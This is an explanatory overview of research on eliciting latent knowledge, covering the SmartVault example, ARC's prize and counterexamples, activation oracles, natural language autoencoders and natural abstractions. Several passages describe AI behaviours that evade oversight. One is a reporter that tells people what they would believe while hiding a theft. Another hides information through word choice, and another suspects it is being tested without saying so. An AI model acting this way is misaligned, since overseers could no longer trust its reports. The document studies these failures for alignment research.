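To tell the two reporters apart, developers could look for cases where people watching the video are wrong but someone else knows the truth. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. If the operator labels this case, a direct translator's answer will match the label, but the answer of a reporter that imitates the viewer won't.

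But a reporter could also imitate a much more careful viewer, who checks for all 100 flaws. This viewer would notice that the operator had used flaw 9, since the operator's plan involves only concepts that people have. The reporter would do perfectly in training and then fail if the AI found an attack that no person could have thought of. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that corrupts the computer's memory using a fact about transistors that people don't know. The owner understands what it means for the diamond to be gone, but she lacks the concept that would explain how it could be gone when everything looks normal.

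#### Teaching people with debate and amplification

If people don't understand the physics, perhaps AI systems could teach them. Systems trained with debate or amplification could propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results. An operator who had learned the new physics could use it to stage attacks and label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this works and that the systems honestly describe what they find.

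Their counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors, and the adjustments don't have to make sense to anyone. Science improves people's understanding through changes they can follow, even when AI systems do most of the work. There is no obvious reason why both processes should need the same resources to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more resources to train.

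This matters because "Eliciting latent knowledge" seeks a solution that uses only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. Otherwise, someone who skips the explanations can build an equally capable system for less money. Suppose training the predictor costs $100 million and explaining everything it knows would cost $10 billion. If developers can spend only a little over $100 million, people will learn just part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would pass every test they could set, but it would miss an attack that relied on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

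Christiano and colleagues don't claim to have shown that explanations take this much work. They acknowledge that someone might prove that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample. Developers could also force the predictor to use familiar concepts, but this might make its predictions worse than those of less cautious developers' predictors.

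#### Adopting the model that predicts best

Imitative generalisation is an attempt to use the efficiency of gradient descent to improve people's own models of the world. It searches over changes *Z* that people could make to their beliefs and looks for the one that maximises

log *P*(*Z*) + Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *Z*)

Here *P*(*Z*) is how likely people think *Z* is before they see the data. Each *xᵢ* is an input, such as the start of a video and a sequence of actions, and *yᵢ* is what actually happened next. *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *Z*) is the probability people would give to *yᵢ* if they accepted *Z*. People can't try out millions of changes, so a trained model predicts what they would say.

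Suppose one possible *Z* adds the missing fact about transistors. People give this fact a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, but accepting it makes each of 100 observed videos 10% more likely. Together, the videos become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely, which more than makes up for the low starting probability. The search could therefore find the fact even if ordinary science would have required too many resources. People could then use it to operate the vault and label the results.

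Suppose another change replaces people's whole model with an unfamiliar one that has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People give this model a one in a million chance, but it makes each video 20% more likely. Over 100 videos, that multiplies to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, so this change scores higher than the first. People who adopt it can predict the videos very well, but they no longer know how to tell whether the diamond is in the vault. It might be even worse if the new model kept a variable called "diamond" that meant something else, because people might not notice.

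This is the ontology mismatch counterexample. Imitative generalisation rewards predictions about the video, so it does nothing to preserve the concepts people need to ask their questions.

### What flawless decomposition leaves unsolved

The remaining problem is how to match a person's concepts to the parts of an unfamiliar model, which Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification. They are tentatively hopeful because people can look inside the model and watch how it makes predictions, even if they could not have discovered it by doing science.

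Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who run a simulation of our universe giving us its code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the results into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules. But people could study the code as it ran, and the right correspondence between its variables and everyday things might be obvious once they found it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that finding it could take as little as a few years.

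But they also want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model, even if nobody has time to carry out the procedure. People could then apply it in principle, either in a large team or through debate. Suppose Alice says that variable 7,114 tracks the diamond, and Bob says it tracks only what the camera shows. They can break the dispute into as many subquestions as they like, but the judge still needs a reason to prefer one answer when both fit everything she has observed. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate and amplification would leave ELK unsolved even if all their other problems were solved. Christiano's earlier work on bridging hypotheses was a speculative attempt to solve the same problem.

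The difficulty of translation depends on how the AI's concepts differ from people's. An AI might think about atoms where people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider this example useful but unlikely, and think the translation might be relatively easy to find. Or an AI might predict the distant future from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without ever representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's thinking doesn't divide into anything people would recognise as concepts.

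*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that ontology identification could be anywhere from 5% to 50% of what remains to be solved in ELK. A predictor may also contain learning processes of its own, which raise further difficulties.

### Penalties for the human simulator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, developers might be able to use differences in how the reporters work. During training, developers could penalize a reporter for some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, training then favors the one with the smaller penalty.

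#### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. A penalty for complexity might therefore favour the translator.

But the human simulator stays roughly the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator's rules can become more complicated. Suppose a person's model takes 1 million parameters to describe. Translating from a simple predictor might take only 10,000, but if the predictor represents the world in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the rules for counting the people in a room might take 10 million. The penalty would then favour the human simulator.

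#### Computation time

A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even a simple question. A direct translator can use inferences that the predictor has already made, so it might be faster.

This advantage may disappear if the predictor is extremely large. With 10¹³ variables, even a quick look at each relevant one could take a long time, while the human simulator can stay fast if the training questions don't require very hard human reasoning. Adding very hard questions doesn't necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on a question that depends on, say, breaking an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach than about a complexity penalty, because they can't rule out a clever set of questions on which translation would be faster.

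A related penalty applies to reporters that depend on the predictor's later calculations. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has calculated that a thief takes it. A human simulator also needs the predictor's calculations of what the rest of the video will show. But suppose a thief hacks the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he controls the camera, the predictor's calculations already show that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief takes it. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point answers sooner than a direct translator could, but incorrectly.

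#### Inconsistency

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. For example, suppose people think a successful defence and a hacked camera are independent and each very unlikely beforehand, and that either would explain why the diamond looks safe during a robbery. When they see a safe-looking diamond, they think each explanation has about a 50% chance and that both together are very improbable.

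If the diamond looks safe in half of the robberies, a human simulator will put the overall chance of a successful defence at about 25% and the chance of hacking at about 25%. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 6% of robberies, but the simulator's answers imply that they almost never happen together. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the reporter is using a different model from the one that predicted the videos.

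A more sophisticated reporter could look for answers that pass these checks. It could also add correlations in the opposite direction and so appear more consistent than a direct translator. It is unclear whether it could do this with little computation, and Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at about 50%.

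### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training strategies. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it could still fail in a new way. ARC described counterexamples to the winning approaches it discussed.

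One group of proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and output, from the reporter's answers. A human simulator's answers contain no information about a theft that leaves no trace on the video, so a human simulator should earn less reward than a direct translator.

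However, the reporter could hide information in its wording. It could say "the diamond is on the pedestal" in some cases and "on the pedestal is the diamond" in others, and the second AI could learn what the difference meant. Ten such choices could distinguish 1,024 states. Developers could restrict the wording, but the reporter could also send information through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Stricter rules about relevance and consistency make this harder, so the remaining counterexample must also assume that the reporter can still find an efficient code.

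Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that requires the reporter's answers to change gradually. In a series of hypothetical robberies, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking 1 second in the first robbery, half a second in the second, a quarter of a second in the third, and so on. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, and a direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in both, but a human simulator's answer suddenly changes to "safe" in the tenth.

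The problem is how to measure whether the world has changed only a little. The predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the list only slightly, but the new list can describe a very different world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly. The Alignment Research Center had found no definition of gradual change that avoided this problem.

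### Many mappings fit the same answers

A reporter that always translates may still not give people the information they want. Suppose it has a dictionary that links each human word to something in the predictor, and always reports what is true according to that dictionary. Training selects a dictionary that makes people's labels true, but an enormous number of dictionaries may do this.

A tiny predictor with ten yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. We can give "the diamond is in the vault" a meaning by choosing the states in which it is true. If people label the sentence true or false in 500 of the states, the other 524 remain undecided, so 2⁵²⁴ different meanings (more than 10¹⁵⁷) fit all the labels.

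Most of these meanings are bizarre, and a penalty for complexity would eliminate them. But it might not eliminate "the camera shows a diamond", which could be simpler than the intended meaning. It might also leave "extra cameras around the vault would show a diamond". A reporter that used this meaning would detect a photo taped over the real camera but not a convincing fake diamond.

In 1981, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued more generally that we can change what all the words in a language refer to and still keep every true sentence true, as long as the changes compensate for one another. For example, a dictionary could link "diamond" to the predictor's variable for eggs and change its other entries to match.

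Any consistent set of first-order sentences is also true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore predict what people would say about the vault and then look for a dictionary that makes it true. A finite predictor might not have enough variables for this to always work. Where it did work, the reporter would be honest by its own dictionary but no more useful than a human simulator. *ELK Thought Dump* similarly treats semantics, the question of how things get their meaning, as the central problem of ELK.

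More labels would rule out some of the wrong dictionaries, but people can label only the cases they understand. Developers could also study the predictor directly. Suppose a variable first appeared when the training videos began to include diamonds, and changing its value makes the diamond vanish from every camera's predicted video. This would be good evidence about what the variable means.

Researchers in interpretability, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, already look for evidence like this. Christiano and colleagues think it could help, most easily if a single variable or a simple combination of variables represents the diamond. It is harder to use when the human concept corresponds to an extremely complicated function of the predictor's variables. A researcher who can choose any function may find one that behaves like "diamond" because she has built the concept into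 it herself.

### ARC's later direction

ARC then looked for ways to detect tampering without a full dictionary. In mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, developers first look for an explanation of why the predictor usually predicts that the camera will show a diamond. In ordinary cases, the explanation should involve the diamond being there and the camera working. They then check whether the same explanation applies when it predicts a diamond in a new case. If the prediction depends on a hacked camera instead, they reject the plan, even if they can't say what has happened.

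This would be very useful for missing concepts, because people could tell that something unusual had produced the picture without understanding the transistor attack. But some unusual explanations are harmless. For example, a new kind of lock might protect the diamond in a way that never came up in training, so developers would still need to tell harmless explanations from harmful ones.

The approach also needs an exact account of what an explanation is. ARC has worked on heuristic arguments, which are like proofs but allow for uncertainty and can turn out to be wrong. Critics have objected that this version of ELK may be impossible to falsify. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies. If "knowing" just means that a different explanation applies, no such predictor can exist. The approach would then succeed by definition,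 whether or not that definition captures what people ordinarily mean by knowledge.

By 2025, ARC's theoretical work had narrowed to estimating a network's average output from its parameters more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Success at this is much easier to test than a claim about a network's latent knowledge. The work might eventually provide the kind of explanation that anomaly detection needs, but it is still far from producing a reporter for the SmartVault.

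### Models that describe activations in words

Other researchers have built systems that resemble reporters. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The training set consisted of about 1 million examples, divided among questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came before or after the ones that produced the activations.

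Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to hide information. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was given activations from conversations that didn't reveal the word. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, it identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four kinds of test.

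These results are encouraging because the oracles were not trained on activations from models with secrets. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the possibility that an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text rather than from the model's knowledge. Such an oracle would resemble a human simulator, which recovers the video and then reasons as a viewer would. Both can do very well on questions whose answers are clear from the text or video.

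The secret-word test partly addresses this problem, since an oracle can sometimes report the secret even though it isn't in the text. But people chose the secrets and knew all the concepts involved, so the test doesn't show what an oracle would do if a fact depended on a concept that people lacked.

An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention tampering, that may be only weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

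#### Natural language autoencoders

Another method doesn't need correct answers to questions about activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into an activation. Both models are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers use this indirect test because they don't know what an activation encodes, so they can't check a description directly.

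Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Before the main training, they teach both models to work with summaries of text, which usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded too readily that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data. In another experiment, the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". Researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words, and used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the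 model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, which is evidence that the description captured something that affected its behaviour.

They also found false details in the descriptions. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Descriptions tend to be right about the general theme, and claims that recur in the descriptions at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

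This training doesn't reward a description for agreeing with what people believe, which removes the most direct incentive to be a human simulator. But it doesn't reward honesty either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction test doesn't require a description to be readable or to mean the same thing as the activation. They keep the descriptions readable by first training on summaries and then penalizing movement too far from that starting point.

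The method is similar to the 2022 proposals in which a second AI guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, so the same counterexample could apply. A description might read like ordinary English but carry some of its information in an arbitrary choice of words. The reconstructions also leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could be due to a concept with no English name. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether either happens.

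One important use of the descriptions is to find out when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe the model's beliefs, so they compare inputs that should make it more or less suspicious. The descriptions mention testing more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track suspicion to some extent. But researchers could design the comparison only because they already knew what a test was and what might give one away. For a concept that no human has, they wouldn't know which inputs to compare.

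## Whether AI systems and people end up with matching concepts

If AI systems rarely use concepts that people lack, missing concepts are a minor problem for question decomposition. The mismatches that Christiano and colleagues describe, such as an AI that predicts the future from principles about how ideas spread, are hypothetical. Researchers disagree about what to expect from real systems. John Wentworth thinks different learners will mostly settle on the same concepts, because the world makes some concepts more useful than others. Chris Olah thinks an AI's concepts become easier to understand as the AI approaches human ability, and more alien once it surpasses human ability.

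### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, sets out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first part is that, for most systems, a short summary contains nearly everything needed to predict things far away from the system. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know whether a balloon will burst can ignore nearly all the details and use the temperature and pressure. The second is that many different kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries. In a short outline of the idea, Wentworth adds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

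One reason to believe this is that people learn words from very few examples. If "dog" could mean any collection of objects, a child would need an astronomical number of examples to work out which one her parents meant. If there were only a million possible meanings, 20 well-chosen examples could be enough, since each can rule out half of those that remain. So something must narrow down the meanings before the child hears the word, and Wentworth thinks the structure of the world does much of this. But children also have very similar brains, which could narrow the meanings down too, and an AI doesn't have a brain like theirs.

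Several commenters on Wentworth's post objected that even people don't always share concepts. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. Another commenter thought that a learner might well recover the concept of a tree from trees, but that "justice" depends on human instincts and history as well as what it describes. A third distinguished the claim that short summaries are useful from the claim that each system has only one good summary. Competing schools within a science seem to count against the second claim.

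Wentworth replied that his hypothesis doesn't require every mind to use every natural concept. A prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would probably never have needed a concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are separate from one another, like whole numbers, so two people who both have a concept of snow can't have slightly different ones without noticing.

The hypothesis gives people a reason to expect their own concepts somewhere inside an AI, which would help with eliciting latent knowledge. But even if the hypothesis is true, the AI may also have found natural concepts that no person has discovered yet. One commenter compared people in this position to ancient cultures that had no number zero.

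Some natural summaries may also be too big for a human brain. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence that trees of one kind have in common. It helps predict things about many different trees, but nobody can keep it all in mind. People can still refer to it, discuss how to estimate it and work out what they could predict from it. A judge might be able to use an AI's concept in the same way, as long as no leaf question depends on its details.

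### Olah's picture

Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) describes how Olah expects interpretability to change as models improve. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Better models have clearer concepts. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached roughly human level, after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

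In a comment, Olah called this account pretty accurate. He guessed that AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players, must have abstractions those players lacked, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected later abstractions to take more and more work to understand, but to be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them. So the concepts Olah calls alien are mostly hard to learn, and he doesn't claim that people could never learn them.

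Hubinger suspected that the decline after human level comes from assuming that an unaided person does the interpreting. A person aided by amplification might keep up, at least with concepts that merely take a lot of work to learn.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post later, thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak. Researchers had identified apparent concepts in these networks without knowing how the networks computed them. When they searched widely for the image that most strongly activated a neuron, they often got something bizarre. Filan also pointed out that neuroscientists can't recover most human concepts from the wiring of a brain, even when other people understand those concepts easily. An AI could have familiar concepts that were just as hard to find. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a Go program, though researchers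 have since extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero.

### Natural latents

A theorem can make part of this dispute precise. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* announced a research project, and *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of that project, distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of mathematics describes them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) mainly address the mathematics. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, even if it knows very little about how the other agent thinks.

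Wentworth and Lorell's agents are called Alice and Bob, but here the two aren't debating. Each has a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each model also contains a latent variable, which the agent uses to explain the observations but doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent variable is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's model gives every combination of *X₁* and *X₂* the same probability as Bob's does, though the latent variables may be completely different.

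Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** *P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | Λ) = *P*(*X₁* | Λ) × *P*(*X₂* | Λ). Once an agent knows Λ, learning *X₁* tells it nothing more about *X₂*, so Λ accounts for everything that connects the two.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*) for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. For example, suppose all the balls in two boxes are the same colour, but the number in one box is unrelated to the number in the other. Alice can learn the colour by opening either box, so the colour is redundant. Once she knows the colour, she learns nothing more about one box by looking in the other, so the colour also mediates.

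Now suppose Bob has some other variable that mediates between the boxes. If knowing its value still left him unsure whether the balls were red or blue, the colours in the two boxes would be independent given that value, and they would sometimes differ. But they never differ, so Bob's variable must determine the colour. It may contain much more than the colour, and Bob may have no word for "red", but Alice's variable is a function of his.

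Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general. If both agents' variables mediate, Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. No weaker condition is enough, because Bob could use *X₁* itself as his variable. *X₁* mediates because once he knows it, he has nothing left to learn about it from *X₂*. He could equally use *X₂*, so Alice's variable has to be a function of *X₁* alone and also of *X₂* alone, which is the redundancy condition.

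The guarantee goes in only one direction, because Bob's variable could include the number of balls in the first box, which Alice can't work out from the colour. Each variable is certain to be a function of the other only if both are natural latents.

#### Two thousand flips of a coin

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also work out an approximate case. Someone has a coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

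The flips are independent once the coin's bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have more heads than tails, and so the same median. But if the coin is close to fair, the medians can differ, because one batch might have 510 heads and the other 490.

Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6% of the possible coins, and each has up to one bit of uncertainty.

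In general, if the mediation error is *ε*ₘ and the redundancy error is *ε*ᵣ, the theorem for two observations guarantees that

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ

Here Λ is the mediating variable, Λ′ is the redundant one, and *H*(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. For the coin, the formula gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So if Alice thinks only about which side the coin favours and Bob thinks about its exact bias, her concept is very nearly a function of his, namely "heads if the bias is above one half".

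Alice's concept doesn't mediate, however. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time both favour heads, so even if she knows the coin favours heads, she could predict the second batch much better after seeing 940 heads in the first. The exact bias wouldn't satisfy redundancy, because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. She could round the bias, but with fine rounding the two batches will often give different values, and with coarse rounding her variable will omit something that both batches reveal.

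The proven bound also gets worse as the number of separate observations increases. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observations, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

### Where the guarantee stops

Many useful variables aren't redundant. Suppose Alice explains why two brothers have similar heights by giving their family a score for the genes and upbringing they share. She can't work out the score from either brother's height alone, because many other things affect height. If Bob's variable is the first brother's height, Alice's score isn't a function of it, so a translation isn't guaranteed. The same is true of anything that leaves evidence in only one place.

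A small average error can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose *X₁* is what the SmartVault's camera shows, *X₂* is what someone would find on the pedestal, and the diamond is missing in 1 of every 1,000 cases where the camera shows one. When the camera shows a diamond, its picture leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, less than a fifth of the error in the coin example. Bob could do what a human simulator does, which is to use the picture as his variable and say every time that the diamond is there. He would miss every theft and still be within the bound.

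The theorem is also less useful for missing concepts than for translating familiar ones. To apply it to a missing concept, we have to let the AI play Alice and the judge play Bob. If the AI's concept is natural, and the judge's concepts fully explain how the two observations are related, then the AI's concept is a function of the judge's concepts. But a judge who lacks the AI's concept probably can't fully explain the relationship. In the protein example, the AI uses the way a protein folds to predict recovery better than any biologist can. The AI and the judge therefore make different predictions, but the theorem assumes that their predictions agree.

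The judge could instead use the raw measurements of the protein. If the AI's concept is natural, it is a function of those measurements, so it can be defined in terms she knows, though the definition is perhaps impossibly long. The theorem also provides no method for finding the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to figure out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard.

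The properties of natural latents suggest why different learners might converge on the same concepts. A natural latent contains the least information that fully explains how two observations are related, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to represent it. It also contains the most information that either observation alone reveals, so it suits a system that must not depend too heavily on any one input. These arguments are reasonable, but they aren't part of the theorem, and whether trained networks behave this way has to be tested empirically.

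### Whether models agree with one another

Wentworth and Lorell think existing networks converge to a high degree. Their evidence includes *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues tested this by giving pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the 10 others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions, and counted how many of the 10 matched. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than 2 of the 10 matched on average. This is still far above chance, which would give about 0.01 with roughly 1,000 pictures. They left open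 whether the gap from perfect agreement is noise or a real difference in how the models represent the world.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the vectors that different models use to represent texts, without any matching pairs to learn from. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct vectors, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the models organised texts in unrelated ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the convergence on measures that compare whole representations, but the same items still tended to be neighbours in different models.

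Even perfect agreement between AI systems would be little evidence about whether people lack any of their concepts, because two systems could share a concept that no person has. The systems in these studies also learned from photographs people took and texts people wrote, which could make them agree with one another, and with people, more than the structure of the world alone would. An AI that learned mainly from protein measurements or from playing against itself might have less in common with people.

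### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers can also look inside a single model for concepts that people lack, but they may have trouble recognising one. If part of a network's activity has no explanation, it may be that nobody has found the explanation yet. The model may also be using a concept that it doesn't readily put into words but that a person would understand at once. Or people may be unable to understand the concept even with a good explanation. Only this last case would be a lasting problem for decomposition, and it is the hardest to test.

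Sparse autoencoders mostly provide evidence about what researchers have yet to explain. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each of a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

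The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reproduce can matter a great deal. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the approximations of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

But people may have a concept that is missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, and people can understand the others too. Joshua Engels and colleagues later found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of an autoencoder's error, and that the other half seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary would find. Some of the remaining error may therefore not consist of features. That is a problem for this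 method, but we still don't know whether people could understand that part of the error in some other form.

People may not understand the explained 65% of the variance either, because a feature counts towards it whether or not anyone can say what it represents. A dictionary could therefore explain all the variance and still contain features that nobody can interpret.

Researchers have also found categories that they hadn't asked for. In *Asking without Telling* (2020), a classifier used the representations of BERT and ELMo, two early language models, to sort words and phrases into groups of its own before giving its answer. Some groups matched existing linguistic categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others went beyond the standard labels, for example by separating large numbers from small ones, a distinction the researchers had not supplied but understood immediately. However,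 they could easily describe only the groups that made sense to them, so this is weak evidence that most of a model's categories make sense to people.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies which of a model's internal representations the model can report. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word or piece now or later.

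To find the directions, they calculate how a small change at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final layer at the same position and every later one:

*J*_ℓ = 𝔼[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h* is the vector of activations, and 𝔼 is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging isolates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in any one text. Multiplying the result by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word gives a direction for each word.

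Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Another experiment shows why it doesn't follow that at least 90% of what goes on in the model is inexpressible.

The researchers recorded the model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a vector for each concept. They split each vector into a verbal part, which the word directions could describe, and a remainder. The verbal part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one concept for another before it answered. Swapping the verbal part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers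 in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

About 93% of the model's representation of soccer plays almost no role in its ability to output the word "soccer", but that part still belongs to a concept everyone knows. The figure describes how the model stores information it can report, and doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge people could understand.

A model may also use a familiar concept without preparing to name it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the words the lens picked out. When they instead asked it when the events took place, "past" did appear as the model read the same passage. A supervisor could learn about such a concept by asking the right question.

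Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the word directions to test which tasks depend on them. The model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning dropped to near zero under the strongest suppression. This is encouraging for decomposition, because a judge would want to inspect steps like these. But the intermediate answers in these questions had ordinary names, so the experiment would not have shown whether the model sometimes reasons through concepts that have no name.

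The lens can produce only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, a token being the unit in which the model reads and writes. Even a familiar idea such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a person has to notice that they belong together. Most features from sparse autoencoders don't align with the word directions, but those features mainly relate to syntax and bookkeeping, so they are unlikely to be deep concepts foreign to people.

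The most likely place to find a concept that people lack is among the readouts that Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret. At some positions, the highest-ranked words made no sense to them. They don't know whether these words reflected noise, a concept without a one-word name, or real content they failed to recognise, and they didn't measure how often this happened.

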